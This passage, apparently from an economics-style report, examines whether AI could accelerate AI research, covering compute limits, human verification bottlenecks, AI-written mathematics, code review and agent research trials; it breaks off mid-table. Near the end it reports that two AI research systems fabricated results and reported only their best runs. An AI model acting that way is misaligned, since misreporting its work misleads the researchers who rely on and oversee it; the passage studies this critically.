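Davidson thinks σ in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, higher than most estimates from the rest of the economy. His most concrete reason is that abundant AI researchers could get more out of each chip. They could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, catch subtle bugs and work on improvements that need little computing, such as better software around a finished model. A washing-machine factory has no comparable options, so manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research. Only one route to better AI has to work, so companies could choose the one that needs the fewest chips.

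He also finds the low estimates hard to believe because, with σ at 0.5, even trillions of perfect researchers could only double the pace of progress. He considers any limit below ten times today's pace implausible, based partly on conversations with AI researchers. This intuition is reasonable, but some of the people Forethought interviewed gave answers well below ten for a 900-fold increase.

His reply to the idea that only full-size experiments count is stronger. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that companies could run fell sharply over the past decade. If researchers and full-size experiments were strict complements, AI software progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is still consistent with a σ somewhat below one, because the number of researchers was also rising quickly and could have made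 up for part of the drop in experiments.

More efficient software might also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. But Whitfill and Wu note that the same improvement makes the next training run more efficient too, so the number of full-size experiments stays the same. More efficient experiments therefore help only if companies can learn from tests that are small compared with their newest models.

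Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Davidson, call the evidence on computing limits mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Researchers already extrapolate from very small tests, but such tests may show little about what works at the largest scales. More computing has also made some past software improvements possible. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when trained with a lot of computing and fairly small ones otherwise. Past software progress therefore probably overstates what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

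Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI software alone could raise effective training computing 100,000-fold in less than a year. He also says that any σ between 0.83 and 1 gives much the same result until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. His formula doesn't quite support this. In the table of ceilings, a 1,000-fold increase in labor makes progress 10 times as fast when σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast when σ is 1, so the limit would start to matter earlier than he suggests.

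### Why past estimates may not apply

The estimates from the rest of the economy come from studies in which, according to Davidson, the ratio of labor to capital often varies by only about a factor of two. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's chips for running models can produce about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one test of AI research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could run 20 million AI researchers, and the paper's range is 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. A formula fitted to a twofold change may be badly wrong, in either direction, for an increase of several thousandfold.

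Long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because firms need years to reorganize around a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize in days or weeks. Past studies also measured the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers might become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight human AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company.

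AI labor runs on chips, which also complicates the comparison. Whitfill and Wu's method relies on wages and chip prices moving separately. For AI researchers, the wage is mostly the cost of chips, so cheaper chips make both labor and experiments cheaper. The relative price of labor and experiments then depends on how efficiently the software runs, and no past study has observed that.

Davidson suggests that, with unlimited AI researchers, labor could replace chips entirely, because the researchers could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. But doing the arithmetic this way would take far more computing than running the experiment.

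### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between running AI researchers and running their experiments. Suppose it has 100 human researchers and 100 racks of chips. Each rack can run either experiments or ten AI researchers, each as good as a human. Labor and experiments have equal weight in producing output, which starts at 100.

| Racks running AI researchers | Researchers, human and AI | Racks running experiments | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
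|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 200 | 90 | 124 | 140 |
| 16 | 260 | 84 | 127 | 160 |
| 50 | 600 | 50 | 92 | 249 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 303 |

If σ is 0.5, the company does best by giving about 16 racks to AI researchers, and output rises by only 27 percent. Giving them half the chips would leave the company worse off than having no AI, because 600 researchers would compete for half the experiments. If σ is 2, the company does best by giving them 90 racks, which triples output.

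Better software raises the best possible output in both cases. If each rack could run 100 AI researchers instead of ten, that output would be about 167 with σ at 0.5 and about 2,550 with σ at 2. With σ at 0.5, the company should then cut the AI researchers' share from 16 racks to eight, since a few racks would provide all the labor it can use. With σ at 2, it should raise their share from 90 racks to 99.

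This suggests a way to learn about σ from how companies use their computing power. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The share must therefore have started at 1 percent or less, but OpenAI did not say what it is now. A rise from almost nothing fits both columns of the table. If the share later fell while AI kept getting cheaper to run, that would suggest a σ below one. If it kept rising toward 100 percent, σ would probably be above one. Outsiders could tell only if companies published the figures regularly. Theory offers little help so far, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the question of how best to divide chips among all their research uses to future work.

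The example also shows why the estimate of 20 million AI researchers is a kind of upper limit. The estimate is based on using chips that now serve OpenAI's customers, and it includes no additional chips for experiments.

### Where more equipment would come from

Erdil and Barnett argue that if research needs more chips, AI can speed it up substantially only by helping to make those chips. That would mean using AI throughout the chip industry and probably in the industries that supply it. This is partly why they expect broad automation of ordinary work to matter more than automated research. A larger economy could pay for more chips, laboratories and other infrastructure.

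They also think research contributes less to growth than people assume. They estimate that research and development accounts for about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9 percent annual growth in US labor productivity since 1988, or roughly a fifth, while capital investment accounts for about half. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. The estimate of a fifth is open to dispute because the benefits of research that spread to other firms are hard to trace. But even if research were the source of most growth, researchers short of chips would still need someone to build more, so the argument about equipment does not depend on this estimate.

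Outside AI, research equipment is often physical, and people have to operate it. Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of the 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists. Those six included only one of the five most important tasks. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes. Erdil and Barnett's labels are rough guesses, and some tasks they left out of the six, such as planning studies, may not need physical work.

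One researcher Forethought interviewed thought that companies with abundant AI labor should use it to get data from the physical world faster, because a lack of such data already limits fields such as robotics. AI could design laboratories for this purpose, which might look quite different from those with human staff.

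## Whether human checking keeps experts necessary

Even with enough chips and laboratories for its AI researchers, a company still needs human time and expertise to find out which of their results are right. The argument is that when AI produces candidate results almost for free, experts who can tell which ones are correct and worth using become the scarce input, so AI makes them more valuable and remains a complement to them. OpenAI wrote that for one mathematical result from its GPT-5.2 model, the model did the mathematics while people concentrated on verification and clear writing.

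### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a researcher needs 40 hours to produce a result by herself. AI offers her candidate results at no cost, but only one in five is right, and she needs two hours to check each one. She therefore spends 10 hours of checking on each good result and works four times as fast as before. In general,

gain = hours to do it oneself × share of candidates that are right ÷ hours to check one

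If only one in 25 of the AI's candidates is right, a researcher spends 50 hours checking for each good result, and she would do better to ignore the AI. She breaks even at one in 20, which takes 40 hours of checking.

Machines could do part of every check, such as repeating the calculations, or reject wrong candidates before she sees them. The table gives her hours per good result, with the gain in brackets.

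| Share of candidates that are right | She does all the checking | Machines do 90 percent of each check | Machines reject 90 percent of wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 4 hours (10-fold) | 0.4 hours (100-fold) | 2.2 hours (18-fold) |
| One in five | 10 hours (4-fold) | 1 hour (40-fold) | 2.8 hours (14-fold) |
| One in 20 | 40 hours (none) | 4 hours (10-fold) | 5.8 hours (7-fold) |
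| One in 25 | 50 hours (a loss) | 5 hours (8-fold) | 6.8 hours (6-fold) |

Rejecting wrong candidates helps most when the AI is unreliable, but it can make her at most 20 times as fast, because she still spends two hours on each correct candidate. Doing part of every check has no such limit.

These figures assume that she makes no mistakes when checking. Suppose she accepts every right candidate but also 5 percent of the wrong ones. If one in five is right, she gets 20 good results and four bad ones from 100 candidates. If one in 25 is right, she gets four good results and about five bad ones, and she can't tell which are which. Checking the nine accepted results again would take only 18 more hours and would remove nearly all the bad ones, as long as the second checker didn't miss the same errors as the first.

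### A model in which checking is scarce

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models two costs. The cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the work falls much less, because it depends on human time and on how long people must wait to see whether the work succeeded. As the gap between the costs widens, AI agents can do more and more work that nobody can afford to check. The agents' output grows exponentially, but its real value is limited to what people can verify.

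The model also explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code were early successes. A user can judge their output in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where automation is cheap but checking is unaffordable. They expect many companies to use the output anyway, because the company keeps the gains while other people bear much of the harm.

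The paper gives only limited support to the idea that experts will stay necessary. Catalini and colleagues expect AI agents to acquire much of human judgment, and they criticise economists who treat that judgment as the essential complement to AI. They also call human supervision of AI unstable. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, so automating the routine work reduces the number of future experts. Today's experts also turn what they know into data that trains their replacements. If this is right, the number of people who can check results could fall as demand for them rises.

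The growing gap between the two costs comes largely from the assumption that verification depends on human time. If machines could do most of the checking, the gap would be much smaller. Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI is a tempting shortcut but creates false confidence, because the two systems may share blind spots. The best evidence on how well such checks work comes from mathematics.

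### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

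About 42 percent of the manuscripts' main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For an earlier release of ten results, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI had helped to formalize the proofs in Lean and taken responsibility for their correctness. It described the newer manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

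OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. It also revised 14 others. These 17 papers make up only 2.4 percent of the collection, but hardly anyone had had time to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious.

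If an expert needed 40 hours to check each family without a Lean proof, the whole job would take about 8,600 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. That is a lot compared with three hours of computing per result, but not much for a profession with thousands of members. However, only a few people know each topic well enough to do the checking, and they already had other work planned.

#### What a computer-checked proof establishes

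A Lean proof removes most of the doubt about whether a formal statement is true, but it does not show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked a chatbot to write in Lean a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The wrong proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The computer accepted the Lean proof, but this was no evidence for the original argument.

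Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, a September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. In one step, the paper claims a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. In another, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a great deal to anyone trying to learn from the paper.

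Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean. Their result concerns the hardest possible cases, so good translations of most papers could still be feasible.

People therefore still have to confirm that a formal statement means what the paper claims. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) describes a manuscript in OpenAI's collection that requires a two-dimensional object, but the Lean version omits this condition, according to its documentation. This check can be a small part of the work, however. In a separate project on Brownian motion, the main theorem depends on 227 definitions and results, and a software tool selected 14 of them for people to read. That is about 6 percent, close to the 10 percent left to people in the case where machines do 90 percent of each check, although the selected items may take longer to read.

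AI can help with this step too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 published theorems into Lean and reviewed the translations. Several rounds of AI checks then found mistakes in 11 translations and missing assumptions, mostly trivial, in seven of the original papers. Here AI caught errors that human experts had made in work usually considered their own. By October 2026, an AI system had also produced Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems.

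#### AI reviewers

AI can also review a paper the way a human referee does, without translating it into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a system called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that OpenAI's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held after revision.

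Another of its cases supports Catalini and colleagues' worry about shared blind spots. Twelve separate rounds of AI checks, using some of the strongest models available, found nothing wrong with an early proof of a conjecture that had been open for over 55 years. OSVerify then found an error, although it used an older model than some of the earlier checks. Twelve similar checks were not equivalent to twelve independent referees. The case also suggests that the design of the checking system can matter as much as the model. But these are selected examples, so we can't tell from them how often such a system raises false alarms or misses errors that nobody ever finds.

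#### Correct proofs that people can't use

Many mathematicians complained less about errors than about papers they could not learn from. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, but another mathematician thought the papers he looked at cited earlier work better than before.

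The Lean proofs provide some evidence for the complaint. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. A good intermediate result can shorten a proof because the proof can use it more than once. In OpenAI's collection, 40 percent of proofs were longer with their intermediate results than they would have been without them, against 13 percent in mathlib. A computer checks such a proof just as easily, but a person has to read the extra steps. OpenAI has promised clearer explanations in future releases, so this problem may be temporary.

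The length of AI proofs could be harder to fix. In late October 2026, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The proof runs to 1,147 pages, and OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do. At half an hour a page, a guess that seems low for new mathematics, one careful reading would take about 570 hours. If experts must understand a result before others can build on it, they still limit the pace of research even when a computer has confirmed every line.

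### Software

Programmers have already had to decide what to do when AI produces more than people can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. The company counted merged pull requests, sets of code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product. Each active developer averaged 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The main estimate of AI's own effect is smaller, at 1.46 times, because it removes month-to-month shifts that affected the whole company.

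Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because more people were writing code, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the company moved much of the reviewing to AI.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| A human review with a written comment | 39 percent | 21 percent |
| An automated review | 19 percent | 84 percent |

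The figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, close to the growth in reviewers. So human attention grew only about as fast as the number of people, as the argument about scarce experts predicts. But output grew faster, and the company checked a smaller share of the work by hand.

This did no visible damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after their AI-written changes went in. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary. He and his colleagues warn, however, that their measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, and that any such problems could take longer to appear. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on spending on AI tools.

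Public projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source repositories used in AI research and development. About 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI were reviewed by someone other than the writer. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. The rate was below 30 percent for a group the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review, and that newcomers' work got less scrutiny than core members' work.

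The effort of checking therefore limits output only where people insist on checking. Skipping it is probably riskier in science than in software, because faulty code often fails when someone runs it, while a false finding can stay in the literature for years and mislead the people who build on it.

### Peer review

Scientific publishing depends on researchers checking one another's papers, usually without pay. Suppose a paper needs three four-hour reviews. Someone who writes two papers a year then uses 24 hours of other people's time and should spend as much time reviewing. If everybody published three times as many papers, as the AI adopters studied by Hao and colleagues did, each would need to review for 72 hours a year. Many would probably refuse, or review less carefully.

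OpenAI's release had a similar effect, because the company did the computing and left most of the checking to others. One mathematician found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, which ran to about 40 pages. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A journal could apply the same idea by asking for a machine-checked proof with each submission. Authors would then do more of the work of checking, which seems fair when AI has made writing so easy.

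Software may also take over part of the referee's job. *KAPPA* (2026) uses language models and Lean to check the proofs in statistics papers. It labels each result as verified, correct only if a cited result holds, missing a step in its argument, or false, and it can give a counterexample to a false result. If its translation into Lean fails, it stops and does not count the failure against the paper. A referee with such a report could spend her time on the gaps and on whether the assumptions make sense. But *KAPPA* checks only proofs, and most scientific papers rely on data.

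### How checking differs between fields

Checking can be difficult because it requires expert judgment, or because nobody has built tools to make it easier. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a paper about how companies buy and combine AI services, argues that the second kind of difficulty should shrink as evaluation technology improves. In mathematics, the difficulty seems to be largely of the second kind. Mathematicians could always have written fully formal proofs, but doing so by hand took far too long. OpenAI's model needed about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

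Machine learning has something almost as good for many questions, because researchers can run the experiment and read the score. Only about one in 35 of the changes that Karpathy's agent tried on a small language model helped. If a person had needed two hours to check each change, each success would have taken 70 hours of checking, and the agent would have been useless. Automatic testing avoided that work, although it still needed chips. However, researchers learn little from a score about why a method works.

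In laboratory biology, a computer can check the data analysis, but only an experiment can show whether a proposed mechanism is real. Suppose a biologist needs 10 hours to think of an idea and 100 hours to test it, and one idea in four is right. Each good result then takes her 440 hours. If AI supplies the ideas at the same success rate, a good result takes 400 hours, so she works only 10 percent faster. If AI's ideas are right half the time, a good result takes 200 hours and she works 2.2 times as fast. In such a field, AI helps mainly by narrowing down what to test, as AlphaFold does with proteins. Robots could also take over much of the testing.

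The need for human checking is therefore a weak reason to expect experts to stay necessary in pure mathematics. It is a better reason in biology, although part of the delay there comes from the time that experiments on cells and animals take, not from a shortage of experts.

### Choosing what matters

A correct result can still be useless or already known. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions in published papers that the list's owner, Thomas Bloom, didn't know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Checking the proofs in Lean would not have caught the mistake, because the mathematics was right. Catching it took someone who knew that the website calls a problem "open" when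 Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

Relevance can affect the time a researcher spends per useful result as much as correctness does. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. If one candidate in five is right, as in the first example, and seven in 30 of those are relevant, then only about one in 21 is both. A researcher would spend about 43 hours to get each one, slightly more than the 40 she needs to do the work herself.

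She can avoid most of this work by judging relevance first. If she can do that from an abstract in five minutes, she spends less than two hours discarding irrelevant candidates and 10 hours checking the rest, or about 12 hours per useful result. Judging relevance would take much longer for a result whose importance only becomes clear after somebody has understood it, which is often the case for the best ones.

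Choosing a question is partly the same kind of work, because it means predicting that the answer will be useful, and later events show whether the prediction was right. A machine could learn from that record, as people do. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model is already posing some of its own questions, because a few seemed too specific for anyone at the company to have thought of. OpenAI did not comment. If the mathematicians are right, AI can already produce questions as easily as answers, and people have to judge the questions too.

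Choosing what to research is also partly a matter of preference. No test can determine whether a treatment for a rare disease is worth more than a faster chip, so people may want to keep such decisions even if AI becomes better at predicting consequences. But setting priorities takes far less time than checking results. A funding committee can set the direction for thousands of projects in a few days, so its decisions would not limit research the way that spending two hours of expert time checking each candidate does.

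## How much research AI does on its own today

If people only choose the questions and judge the answers, AI has to be able to do everything in between. Results from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of how close it is. Nobody has run the fixed-hours test or the removal test as cleanly as in the hypothetical laboratory. AI companies have published figures on how their own staff use agents, which are mostly relevant to the fixed-hours test. Academic groups have handed whole projects to agents, which is closer to the removal test.

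### What AI companies report about themselves

Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, one level below full autonomy, which Anthropic did not find in any area. More than 90 percent of the work was at or above level 3, where AI collaborates with people.

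The company built this index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and that no standard method exists yet. Outsiders may be able to check future figures, since Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

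Even an accurate index would not measure the speed-up. If the work that Claude leads took no human time at all and nothing else changed, the same staff would get only 1.35 times as much done. Any further gain depends on how much time people save when they collaborate with Claude. If the work Claude leads takes a tenth of the human hours it used to, collaborative work takes half, and the remaining 10 percent of the work is unchanged, people need about 45 percent of their former hours and get 2.2 times as much done. If collaboration saves only a quarter of the time, they get about 1.7 times as much done.

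A speed-up in this range fits the other evidence. Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, and METR judged in October that there probably was a speed-up of about that size on well-specified tasks. The calculation may overstate the speed-up, because some of the work Claude leads may be extra experiments that nobody would have run without it. Such experiments raise Claude's share of the work without saving anyone time.

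OpenAI announced in early September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In support, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June, agents in the research organization ran for fewer total hours than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The median researcher, ranked by use, spent more than $600 a day on agents at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth spent more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year, enough to pay another member of staff in most laboratories.

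Mainframes were expensive too, so a high bill does not make agents labor rather than tools. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reads the 3.1 figure as how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. That is the safer reading, because running time shows how long agents were busy but not how much they achieved. An agent that spends a day on a dead end still adds a day to the total.

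Some of OpenAI's other figures come closer to measuring output. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. Here agents replaced help from colleagues, who moved on to improving other systems, so it is a small example of substitution.

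High-level planning still accounted for a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. This is only weak evidence that people kept the planning, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured decisions instead of words, in about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Experts got more out of the same system than novices did, as one would expect if AI complements expertise.

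#### How much time an intervention takes

OpenAI found that between January and July 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. By October, agents had improved a lot but still failed or needed help in about two-thirds of all tasks of this length.

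An agent that usually needs help with a day's work is a tool by the removal test. For the fixed-hours test, how long people spend helping matters more than how often they help, and OpenAI has not published that figure. The table assumes that tasks take six hours and all succeed, and that a researcher spends eight hours a day only supervising them.

| Human time per task | Tasks a day | Work done, compared with one person alone |
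|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 32 | 24 times |
| 1 hour | 8 | 6 times |
| 3 hours | 2.7 | 2 times |

An agent that needs fifteen minutes of help on every task would add more to research than one that does half its tasks alone and needs three hours of help on each of the others. The share of tasks done without help, which is the figure companies publish, is therefore a poor measure of how much labor AI adds.

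OpenAI's next target is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Fortune reports that this system would set its own research questions and need less supervision. The plan implies that OpenAI has not yet automated the choice of questions.

### Trials with and without AI

By contrast, an outside trial in 2025 found that AI tools slowed developers down. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly assigned 246 tasks on their own projects to be done with or without AI. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI. They had expected it to make them 24 percent faster, and after the trial they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

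The trial is now out of date as a measurement of AI, since it used tools from early 2025 on large codebases that the developers knew very well. Its finding about self-assessment is less dated. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from staff about how much AI helps them.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 percent less. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. Both probably understate the gain, because many developers did not submit tasks they were unwilling to do without AI, and AI probably helps most on those tasks. This reluctance is making the fixed-hours test harder to run with volunteers, and METR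 decided to change the design.

### Agents given a whole research question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the study Narayanan and Kapoor described in their essay, is the most careful approximation to a removal test. Its method is called a shadow evaluation because an AI agent works on the same question as an unpublished paper. The researchers who wrote that paper give no hint of a promising approach, and the agent cannot find the answer online. Because they have spent months on the question, they can judge the agent's paper in more depth than an ordinary reviewer.

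One question was how the personas that language models can adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model's input no longer resembles its training data. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 for both.

Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents could do all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, used hundreds of hours of chip time, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and produced complete papers with code to reproduce every result. People fixed a bug in the software around the model, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. Before the runs, nine of the 11 co-authors who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

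The research was much worse. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and both reviewers were confident in their rejections. The ideas that the agents dropped too early resembled the authors' own first ideas. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers also broke the conference's page limit, which alone would have led to rejection. The one finding that the authors thought potentially interesting was that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

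AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts and identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they didn't change the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues think the reviewers' performance could matter a great deal for future systems, because if AI can judge research better than it can do it, developers could use its judgments to train better AI researchers. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

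Another weakness of the method is that graders may prefer the approach they took themselves. A run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software failed in nearly all the same ways. The result may not last, given how quickly company figures have changed, and the group plans to repeat the test with newer models. AI as Normal Technology's team spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs, which gives some idea of how much work it takes to find out why a project failed.

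In the study, AI working without people completed the engineering, as a competent assistant would have. It did not answer the research question, which people had supplied.

### Papers that passed peer review

Several AI systems have had papers accepted by scientific conferences, which looks like stronger evidence of independent research. The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, generates ideas, runs experiments on a computer and writes the paper. Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop in 2025, and one scored high enough for acceptance, according to The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation*. That paper reported a negative result, and the team withdrew it as planned. People did not change the papers' scientific content, but they chose which ones to submit.

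The workshop accepted about 70 percent of submissions, so about two of three typical papers would have been accepted. None of the three reached the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32 percent. Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute, did better, with three of four papers accepted after double-blind review. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) notes that the amount of human input varied between them.

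Acceptances are also weak evidence unless the developer reports every attempt. A system whose papers each have a 10 percent chance of acceptance has an 88 percent chance of at least one acceptance in 20 tries. Review itself is partly random. When the NeurIPS conference gave the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

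Developers sometimes say themselves whether their system is a tool or a researcher. *The Agentic Scientist*, a system that coordinates coding agents, contributed to a paper on training neural networks that a 2026 conference accepted for a main talk. Its developers checked the work thoroughly, edited the manuscript and took responsibility for its claims. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes the paper as the work of human researchers who used the system "as a tool".

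AI systems working without people can also produce unreliable papers. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues tested version 2 of The AI Scientist and a similar system, Agent Laboratory. Both fabricated results when experiments went badly, and ran an experiment several times but reported only the best outcome, according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*. Shah said that finding this took a lot of detective work. Kirgis and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in their own logs and found nothing significant. Their agents dropped marketable claims in favour of negative results, so the problem may be limited to particular systems.

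### Agents that choose their own questions

In shadow evaluations and most accepted papers, people chose the question or at least the topic. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) tried to have AI choose the question too, giving an ordinary coding agent written instructions for finding one. The agent looked for problems in other fields that a recent technology might solve, discarded weak candidates and asked a different model to criticise the rest. All five final runs produced a complete paper on a laptop without research input from people, and Fujimura reports every run. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near workshop level.

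People still had a large influence through the instructions, though setting the direction took them very little time, as in the example of the funding committee. In 13 earlier runs, changing the one or two sentences that described the research area coincided with big changes in the questions the agent chose.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes groups of agents that were assigned a topic or a whole field but given no ideas. In a few weeks they produced notes, drafts, proofs and code that their human overseers estimated would take months to review. Much of it appeared to be the kind of incremental advance that makes up most working scientists' output. If so, agents can already do a good deal of ordinary science without anyone suggesting ideas. But nobody has yet established how much of the work is right, so adding agents lengthened the review queue without measurably increasing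 research.

The largest experiment of this kind ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a website for sharing and discussing research papers. The Russian technology site iXBT describes it in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*. Almost 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories, some linked to Stanford, MIT and ETH Zurich, completed 936 studies and published the code and data. They proposed hypotheses, criticised one another's plans, retracted mistaken claims and reran experiments. One laboratory started a journal in which agents were the authors, editors and referees. Agents also found substantial errors in papers written by people.

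Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent human preprints, without knowing which were which.

| Average score out of 10 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
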